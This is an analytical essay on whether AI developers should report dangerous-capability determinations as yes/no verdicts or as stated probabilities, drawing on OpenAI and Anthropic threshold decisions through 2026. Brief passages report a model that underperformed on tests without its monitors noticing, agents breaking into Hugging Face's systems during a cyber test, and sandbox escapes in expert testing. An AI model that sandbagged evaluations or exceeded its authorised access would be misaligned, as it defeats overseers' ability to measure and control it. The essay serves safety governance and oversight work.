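# Yes/No Verdicts and Stated Probabilities in Judging Whether an AI Model Has a Dangerous Capability

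## What a capability determination is and the two ways to state it

A capability determination is an AI developer's formal conclusion on whether one of its models has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The standard example is whether the model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic consider such questions before they release a new model, and the answer affects how heavily they guard it. They usually publish the answer as a verdict of "reached", "not reached" or "cannot rule out". They could also give a stated probability, which is a number or range for how likely it is that the model has reached the level.

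### What developers test for, and who decides

Developers test because they don't choose a model's abilities one by one. Training that makes a model better at explaining a failed lab experiment to a student also makes it better at explaining one to someone growing a pathogen as a weapon, and developers don't know how much better until they test it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Its concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

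A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each kind of ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human stepping in.

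The developer makes the comparison with 2021 because it cares about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The novice threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is similar. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

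The answer can determine which safeguards a company applies and whether it continues development. Anthropic (2026), in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, describes the founding idea as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company adds stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High in biology to the public until safeguards against misuse are in place. If a model reaches Critical, the company has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic's current policy links capability levels to safeguards more loosely, since it separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry and can't promise alone. According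 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this type became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The company that built the model also makes the determination. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because the group also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" about how far to trust the tests. Leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer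 make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the policy requires outside review only in some circumstances.

These people work from lopsided evidence. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and somebody with better prompts or tools may later succeed, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also states that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions in virology is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all might still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know why a culture is contaminated. Anthropic reports that its models have been in this "zone of ambiguity" for biology. They pass most of the quick tests, so the company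 can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A finding of "not reached" often serves as the main claim of a larger argument called a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The argument has a stated objective and a scope outside which it no longer holds. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument, that the model is safe enough because it can't do the harmful thing, even with every safeguard switched off.

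In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so they pick specific ways in which harm could come about, for example that the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They then design capture-the-flag hacking exercises to stand in for this scenario, and the claim becomes that the model did not lift its user above the apprentice's score. Each step makes the claim easier to check but relies on an assumption, such as that the exercises resemble real break-ins. If the model does have the ability, this argument fails, and the developer has to argue that its controls will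 hold or that the model can be trusted not to use what it can do. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood of these arguments, which gives a developer some reason to hope for a verdict of "not reached".

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main claim in arguments like this one is generally binary (deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk"), while the evidence almost never supports it without qualification. Whoever has to decide on the release therefore doesn't know how confident to be in the claim.

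### What a verdict leaves out

Suppose a developer's assessors think there is a 2% chance that model A can give a novice the help described in the biological threshold, and a 40% chance that model B can. If the developer reports only the more likely answer, it reports "not reached" for both models. Both get the same safeguards, and readers can't tell from the verdicts that the assessors think B is much more likely to have the capability. Yet if the assessors' probabilities are right, a developer should expect 0.2 wrong verdicts if it releases ten models like A and four if it releases ten like B.

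A stricter rule creates the same problem at higher probabilities. If the developer reports "cannot rule out" for anything above 5%, A and B fall into different categories, but B now shares a category with a model at 90% that hasn't yet been decisively shown to have the capability.

Developers rarely publish a verdict alone. OpenAI, for example, has committed to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for a deployment decision alongside the result. Readers can use these to roughly estimate the probability that the model has the capability, though their estimate will be rougher than the developer's because they see only a summary of the evidence.

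Developers have also patched the plain yes/no in several ways, and most real determinations sit somewhere between the two pure forms.

Adding categories is one way to address the limits of a yes/no verdict. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium, saying they played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that the extra levels had helped people place models on a scale. "Cannot rule out" is also an added category. Developers who use it usually take precautions, applying the safeguards for a threshold without concluding that the model has reached it. OpenAI says it has done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

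Another is to leave a safety margin below the threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Such a margin implies a probability, because the distance needed depends on how likely the tests are to have missed something, and by how much. An early version of the policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, but in an October 2024 entry in its running log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions for one.

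The third patch keeps the yes/no verdict and adds a statement of confidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was getting harder to rule the threshold out confidently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a similar "not met" with the rider "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes a little further and grades its claims in words, saying that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that one sort of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". These grades are close to stated probabilities, but they only rank the claims, so a reader can't tell whether "unlikely" means 5% or 30%.

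### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A developer that wants to publish a number has to say whether it is the probability that the model has the capability, the probability of harm if it does, or confidence in the argument, because people confuse the three without noticing.

The probability that corresponds to a yes/no verdict is the probability that the model has the capability. It concerns only the model and what a person could do with it.

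A dangerous capability isn't enough to cause harm. Somebody also has to want to cause it, get past the safeguards, and manage all the steps the model can't help with. So a model may well have a capability while the chance of catastrophe stays small. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached this kind of conclusion about automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

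The two probabilities combine by multiplication. Take model B again, at 40%, and suppose (the figure is invented) that a model with the capability would lead to a catastrophe in any given year with probability 1 in 10,000. The yearly risk by this route is

0.40 × 1/10,000 = 1/25,000.

Anyone who reads "40%" as the chance of a catastrophe is therefore wrong by a factor of 10,000, which is one good reason to state what the number measures. Some safety objectives are defined only by the end result. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This is a risk threshold, which caps the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold marks a level of ability.

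Confidence in the argument is the easiest to misread. Barrett and colleagues define it as the probability that the argument adequately supports its main claim, which is separate from any probability stated within the claim. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its inability argument. The remaining 5% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a model can lack a capability even if the argument for its inability is bad. If the argument is sound, the model lacks the capability. If the argument fails, suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has it. The probability that the model has the capability is then 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. If a failed argument instead left the capability nearly certain, that probability would be close to 5%.

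Barrett and colleagues also describe a trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence behind it. A developer can make a strong claim ("the model poses no cyber risk") with lower confidence, or a weaker claim that includes a probability ("the chance of harm above this size is no more than Z%") with higher confidence. Both approaches are honest, but a reader who sees only one percentage can't tell which the developer has taken unless told whether the number is the confidence in the argument or the probability in the claim.

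It matters whether the people who produce these numbers are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true. Of all the claims a well-calibrated assessor puts at 10%, about one in ten should prove correct. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun are wrong one time in twenty, which justifies 95% confidence in the next one. The forecaster can check each forecast by the evening, but a developer makes only a handful of determinations a year and may never learn whether a given one was right. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on the biological question and found the results still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies end.

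### The question

Developers could state a probability in place of the verdict or next to it. The main reasons to do so are that a probability can distinguish model A from model B, that different safeguards may be worth using at different probabilities, and that developers can in principle add up probabilities across models and later score them for accuracy. Ambiguous verdicts have also caused a problem for Anthropic, which reports that its uncertainty about whether models had passed a threshold left it with a weak case for getting other companies and governments to act.

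One of the main reasons for keeping to verdicts is that an if-then commitment needs a definite "if" that outsiders can hold the company to. Another is that the tests may not be able to support a number. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk for their template because a quantitative one would have implied a rigour that nobody can yet deliver, and the same objection applies to a percentage for capability. Lastly, a developer under commercial pressure can lower an estimate from 12% to 8% more easily than it can change "reached" to "not reached", and an outsider is less likely to catch it.

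## What developers' verdicts say and what they set in motion

An if-then commitment requires a developer to say definitely whether a model has crossed a threshold, and developers have often been unable to do so. Since May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that a model does not cross a threshold, that they "cannot rule out" that it does, that they will treat it as if it had, and sometimes that it has. They have paired similar statements with quite different actions, and it's hard to infer a probability from any of the statements.

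### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having concluded that the model passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards guard against misuse of the model and theft of its weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic relies on classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate programs that check users' inputs and the model's answers, and block dangerous content.

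Version 2.2 of the company's policy, which took effect that month, called for this response. Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently below" each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which meant adding the stronger safeguards and then checking whether the model also needed the next level of safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic warned of "a substantial period" in which models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk. Nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic still called the evidence on biology ambiguous.

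A precaution like this works only as well as the safeguards do. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. The company then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In July 2025 OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and other software for its user, by treating it as High in biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that a month earlier the company had announced that its models were approaching that threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. In February 2026 the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. By August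 the company described a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High. That sounds like a finding where there had only been a precaution, though the wording may just be loose.

### Negative verdicts that became harder to give

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model able to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model.

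Version 2.2 attached two requirements to AI R&D-4: ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had identified and dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The sabotage report seems to serve much the same purpose as that written case. So after giving a negative verdict, Anthropic still did most of what a positive one would have required.

It's less clear that the verdict met the test in the company's own rule, which was whether Anthropic could show that the model was sufficiently below the threshold. Saying that the model does not cross the threshold is a weaker claim, and a company that finds a threshold increasingly difficult to rule out must be getting close to failing the test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's wider argument about Opus 4.6, also found weak points in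 the support for that argument. METR doubted that staff surveys give calibrated answers, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which a model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under this version. *Overview*, a third party's summary of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), reports that Anthropic again concluded "not crossed", with less confidence than ever. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, had sped up by a factor between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on when the acceleration is taken to have started. Most of that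 range is above two. Anthropic still judged the threshold not crossed because it attributed the speed-up to human research advances, so the verdict depended more on an explanation of the trend than on its size.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold for automated AI research. It reasoned that the model was about as capable in this area as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. The February verdict used the same words but was about replacing an entry-level researcher, so the two verdicts are not directly comparable.

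Anthropic has also declined to give a verdict when a test score suggested that a model had crossed a threshold. In September 2026, it tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated (models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them) and the targets were simulated people. Both are fair reasons to distrust a high score. But under the version 2.2 rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as passed, because an inconclusive result would not have provided the required showing. Harmful manipulation isn't among the four thresholds in version 3.0's table, which may explain why Anthropic handled this result differently.

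### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer later resolving a "cannot rule out". On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

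The framework prescribes halting further development of a model that reaches Critical. Under the "cannot rule out" verdict, OpenAI paused only the internal uses of Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It continued the other uses under monitoring that covered every setting where the model could take actions, including training. It also tightened protection of the weights and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

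OpenAI's wording changed on 18 August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra meets it.

OpenAI had gathered several kinds of evidence in between. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox to run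 commands on the host machine, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence, and much closer to the threshold than a quiz score would be. The verdict still took some judgement, because the definition requires "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's post describes work on only a few.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. On 28 August it had already restarted a large training run for future versions that it had been holding back. Neither step necessarily breaks the framework, because the halt lasts only until safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI had concluded that Astra's were sufficient. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According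 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

So the pause came with weaker wording than the release did. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, but it attributes that to a separate incident in which its agents, while taking a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only the first pause should therefore count as evidence of the effect of a "cannot rule out" verdict.

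### Verdicts since the release of Astra

Later in September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping novices with known chemical and biological weapons, but concluded that it had not reached CB-2, which concerns helping expert teams create new ones. According to *Overview*, the company had concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2 because the model lacked abilities such as open-ended scientific reasoning and a sense of which hypotheses to drop.

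Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It sets an alert threshold below each one, a test result that prompts a closer look before a model has reached the level. This provides a safety margin, as Anthropic's "sufficiently below" rule also required. The published verdict can still be a plain negative. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists both levels for machine-learning research as "CCL not reached".

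On November 9th, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the uncertain "not met" on automated AI research. The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic amended its stock-market prospectus to announce that it had met the same threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the updated threshold can be met either by a single model that could replace the company's researchers or by a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Counting expectations makes sense, as Zinner points out, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not publish enough of its forecasts for anyone else to check the conclusion.

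The first version of the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, on 26 October, said the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also told investors in the second version that it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model as exceeding it.

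The "met" verdict did not immediately lead to a new safeguard. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and that reports would follow. A few days earlier, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised to publish an account of where the company stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also pushed back the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the delay runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, but it isn't clear whether it was related to the threshold.

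| Date | Developer and model | Words | Evidence cited | Action | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | No finding of a crossing (novice weapons) | Abilities near the threshold, no decisive test | Full ASL-3 safeguards | Still ambiguous in February 2026 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High (biology) | Precaution | Safeguards for High | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | "treated as High" (cyber) | Precaution | Safeguards for High | GPT-5.6 Sol "assessed at" High by August |
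| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "does not cross" (AI research) | Partly subjective assessments | Extra sabotage report | New threshold two weeks later |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | "does not cross" (AI research) | Comparison with Mythos 5 | – | – |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "cannot rule out" Critical (cyber) | A few days of tests, expert views | Pause of some internal work | "may meet" on 18 August |
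| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "meets" Critical (cyber) | New exploits against hardened software | Release with limits on cyber use | – |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | "inconclusive" (manipulation) | Score in the threshold range on a saturated test | – | – |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not | – | ASL-3 safeguards | – |
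| November 2026 | Anthropic, as Zinner reports, expected future models | "met" (AI research) | Forecasts, largely unpublished | Review of the implications | Company report promised |

### The decision rules

The verdicts vary partly because the rules place the burden of proof differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to prove safety if it wanted to avoid the stronger safeguards. It had to show that the model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold without surprising advances in techniques that many people could use. To do so, it had to map the ways the model could cause harm, run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try to draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

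As written, OpenAI's framework is less demanding than Anthropic's old rule. If a model scores below the preset levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend nothing further. The company promises to start work on safeguards early if a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold. For a model with a 20% chance of having the capability, under Anthropic's old rule somebody had to argue that 20% counts as unlikely, and the company applied the full safeguards if the argument failed. OpenAI's promise to start early wouldn't apply to that model, because 20% isn't "likely".

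In practice OpenAI has been more cautious than this clause requires. "Cannot rule out" isn't among the three outcomes the framework lists for the Safety Advisory Group, although the list isn't exhaustive. The framework also calls for additional safeguards during the development of models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and that provision comes closest to covering what OpenAI did with Astra in August.

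Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, another part of the same third-party summary. For each threshold, Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" about harm. At the novice weapons threshold, the argument is that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. A developer can make this argument about a model that has the capability if its safeguards are good. Anthropic doesn't specify how strong the argument has to be, and concedes that companies may differ a lot on what makes a good risk assessment.

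Anthropic also stopped promising to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections either way, but its promise to delay development in order to make the strong argument applies only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can accelerate research that much. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Under either document, the same verdict can lead to different safeguards depending on what other developers have done.

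Both companies keep revising their rules. Anthropic reached version 3.3 on 26 May 2026, its fourth version in about three months, and changed the threshold for novel weapons in the process. In November it was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026. In the 2025 version, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The announcement on 1 September still used the 2025 definition, so the new version had apparently not come out when Astra reached the threshold.

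OpenAI has added checks that don't depend on a capability verdict. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi expects developers to follow the spirit of their thresholds more than the letter. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he thinks the company will act as if it had crossed. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

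### How likely is "cannot rule out"?

"Cannot rule out" covers every probability between the level at which a developer would rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and the level at which it would announce that the model has. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gives a figure for either level. Anthropic's footnote about models not demonstrably close to the threshold suggests a probability near the bottom of this range. The probability for Astra on 7 August was probably nearer the top, since OpenAI cited strong performance and confirmed the capability within a month.

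One confirmation is weak evidence about the earlier probability, though. If OpenAI had put the chance at 30% on 7 August, it should have expected to confirm the capability in three out of ten such cases, and Astra could be one of the three. Finding out what the phrase usually means would require many cases that developers later resolved. They have resolved few so far, and most of the biological cases remain open.

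A negative verdict might seem to imply a low probability, but the dispute over Anthropic's research speed suggests that it can go with a fairly high one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two in its threshold. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. Imagine that this estimate has a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure) and that errors in either direction are equally likely, following a normal distribution. The chance that the true factor is at least two is then

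P(Z > (2 − 1.97)/0.2) = P(Z > 0.15) ≈ 44%.

The probability of having reached the threshold would be lower than that, because the threshold has further conditions. For instance, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Zinner writes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July, although METR found a crossing plausible. That would fit a probability of 20% or 40%, and either would be enough for a more cautious developer to say it "cannot rule out" a crossing.

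The probability that a model has a dangerous capability despite a negative verdict could be higher still if the model hides its ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the company's monitors did not detect it. This happened only under instruction, and OpenAI otherwise found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But a developer whose monitors can miss deliberate underperformance has less reason to trust a low score from its next model.

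Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold implies even less about probability, because the decision also depends on cost. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. Once those safeguards are running, treating the next model as having reached CB-1 costs little. For higher thresholds, the company has warned that the safeguards it once envisaged might be impossible without help from governments and other developers. This may partly explain why, when in doubt, it treats a model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although the model's actual weaknesses could also explain that.

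A model with a 30% chance of having a capability could therefore get a "not met" with a note of uncertainty, a "cannot rule out", or precautionary safeguards with no finding at all. If its tests were bad enough, the verdict could also be "inconclusive". The outcome depends on the developer's rules and on how burdensome the safeguards would be. A "meets" verdict is more informative, at least when it rests on direct demonstrations, as it did with Astra. Anthropic's "met" verdict of November is different because it is a forecast.

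### The zone of ambiguity

Besides using its verdicts to trigger its own safeguards, Anthropic hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In its February 2026 account of why it rewrote the policy, the company concluded that this mostly hadn't happened, because its tests couldn't settle whether models had passed the thresholds they were approaching. Anthropic could apply its safeguards anyway, but it couldn't expect others to accept the same burdens when it wasn't sure there was anything to respond to. It conceded that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

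This is good evidence that a yes/no threshold can fail to persuade people, since Anthropic had little incentive to invent the failure. It's weaker evidence that a probability would have persuaded them. Anthropic names two other obstacles, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet alone, and a percentage removes neither. A government told that there's a 40% chance that a model can help novices build weapons would at least have a specific number to weigh against the downsides of acting, but it could also decide that 40% means "probably not" and wait.

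The company could have eased the problem the ambiguity caused it by defining the higher safeguard levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the point of the policy. Instead it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which is more candid but means that less depends on any one verdict.

### Numbers so far

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September give no probability that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic's February statement on Opus 4.6 gives none for AI R&D-4. The existing numbers measure other things. METR's 1.97 is an estimate of speed, and FutureSearch's figure of about 30% is the chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing its research thresholds by the end of 2027, not the chance that a present model has the ability.

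Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed using another kind of number, a capability score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a shared capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Such a score would give the industry a more precise condition for acting than phrases such as "meaningful help", but it wouldn't show how likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The figures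 OpenAI published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

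## Fixing the claim that the probability is about

If OpenAI had attached a probability to its August statement on Astra, that probability would have covered, among other things, whether the model could exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened" systems. The framework doesn't define "many". Two assessors who agreed on everything Astra could do might have given very different probabilities because one took "many" to mean ten systems and the other a thousand.

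A probability must be about a claim that could turn out true or false. The claim is still too vague if someone who knew every fact about the model, including how experiments that nobody will ever run would come out, would have to ask the developer what it meant.

### Thresholds as written

A model meets Anthropic's novice weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Suppose the all-knowing person reports that a model raises a science graduate's chance of success from 2% to 3%. That is a relative increase of 50% and an absolute increase of one percentage point, and the policy doesn't specify whether either is significant. The threshold also covers "individuals or groups", and a group of thirty graduates may succeed where one would fail. Finally, the policy names no baseline, whereas OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. If the baseline is a novice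 who already has a rival's latest model, hardly any new model will help significantly, even if every model on the market is dangerous.

Anthropic has fixed much of this in the neighbouring threshold for novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic's version 3.0 defined that threshold as significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the May rewrite, a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could manage without recruiting one. Footnotes in Anthropic's July text describe the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes), put the number of experts in the hundreds, and set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These changes leave much less room for disagreement, though people can still dispute what "functionally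 substitute" means.

The rewrite also moved the threshold. The February text required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the later one requires consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. If Anthropic had published a probability of 20% in both April and June, the two figures would have been about different claims.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) in many hardened critical systems, so someone has to decide how many is enough and which systems count as hardened and critical. The other is to carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, which leaves open how new the strategy has to be. When OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, it paraphrased the zero-day condition as exploiting flaws in many well-protected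 systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's "without human intervention" is stricter, since a person who restarts a stuck attempt is intervening without guiding each step. The paraphrase also drops "critical". Astra may well meet the threshold on any sensible reading, but with weaker evidence the verdict could have depended on the reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague".

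The February 2026 wording of Anthropic's working test for automated AI research was ambiguous even though it contained numbers. Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast overall, or that researchers become twice as productive. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the first. The July text gives an example in which a normal year triples computing power and triples the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve that, because twice the input needn't produce twice the rate of progress.

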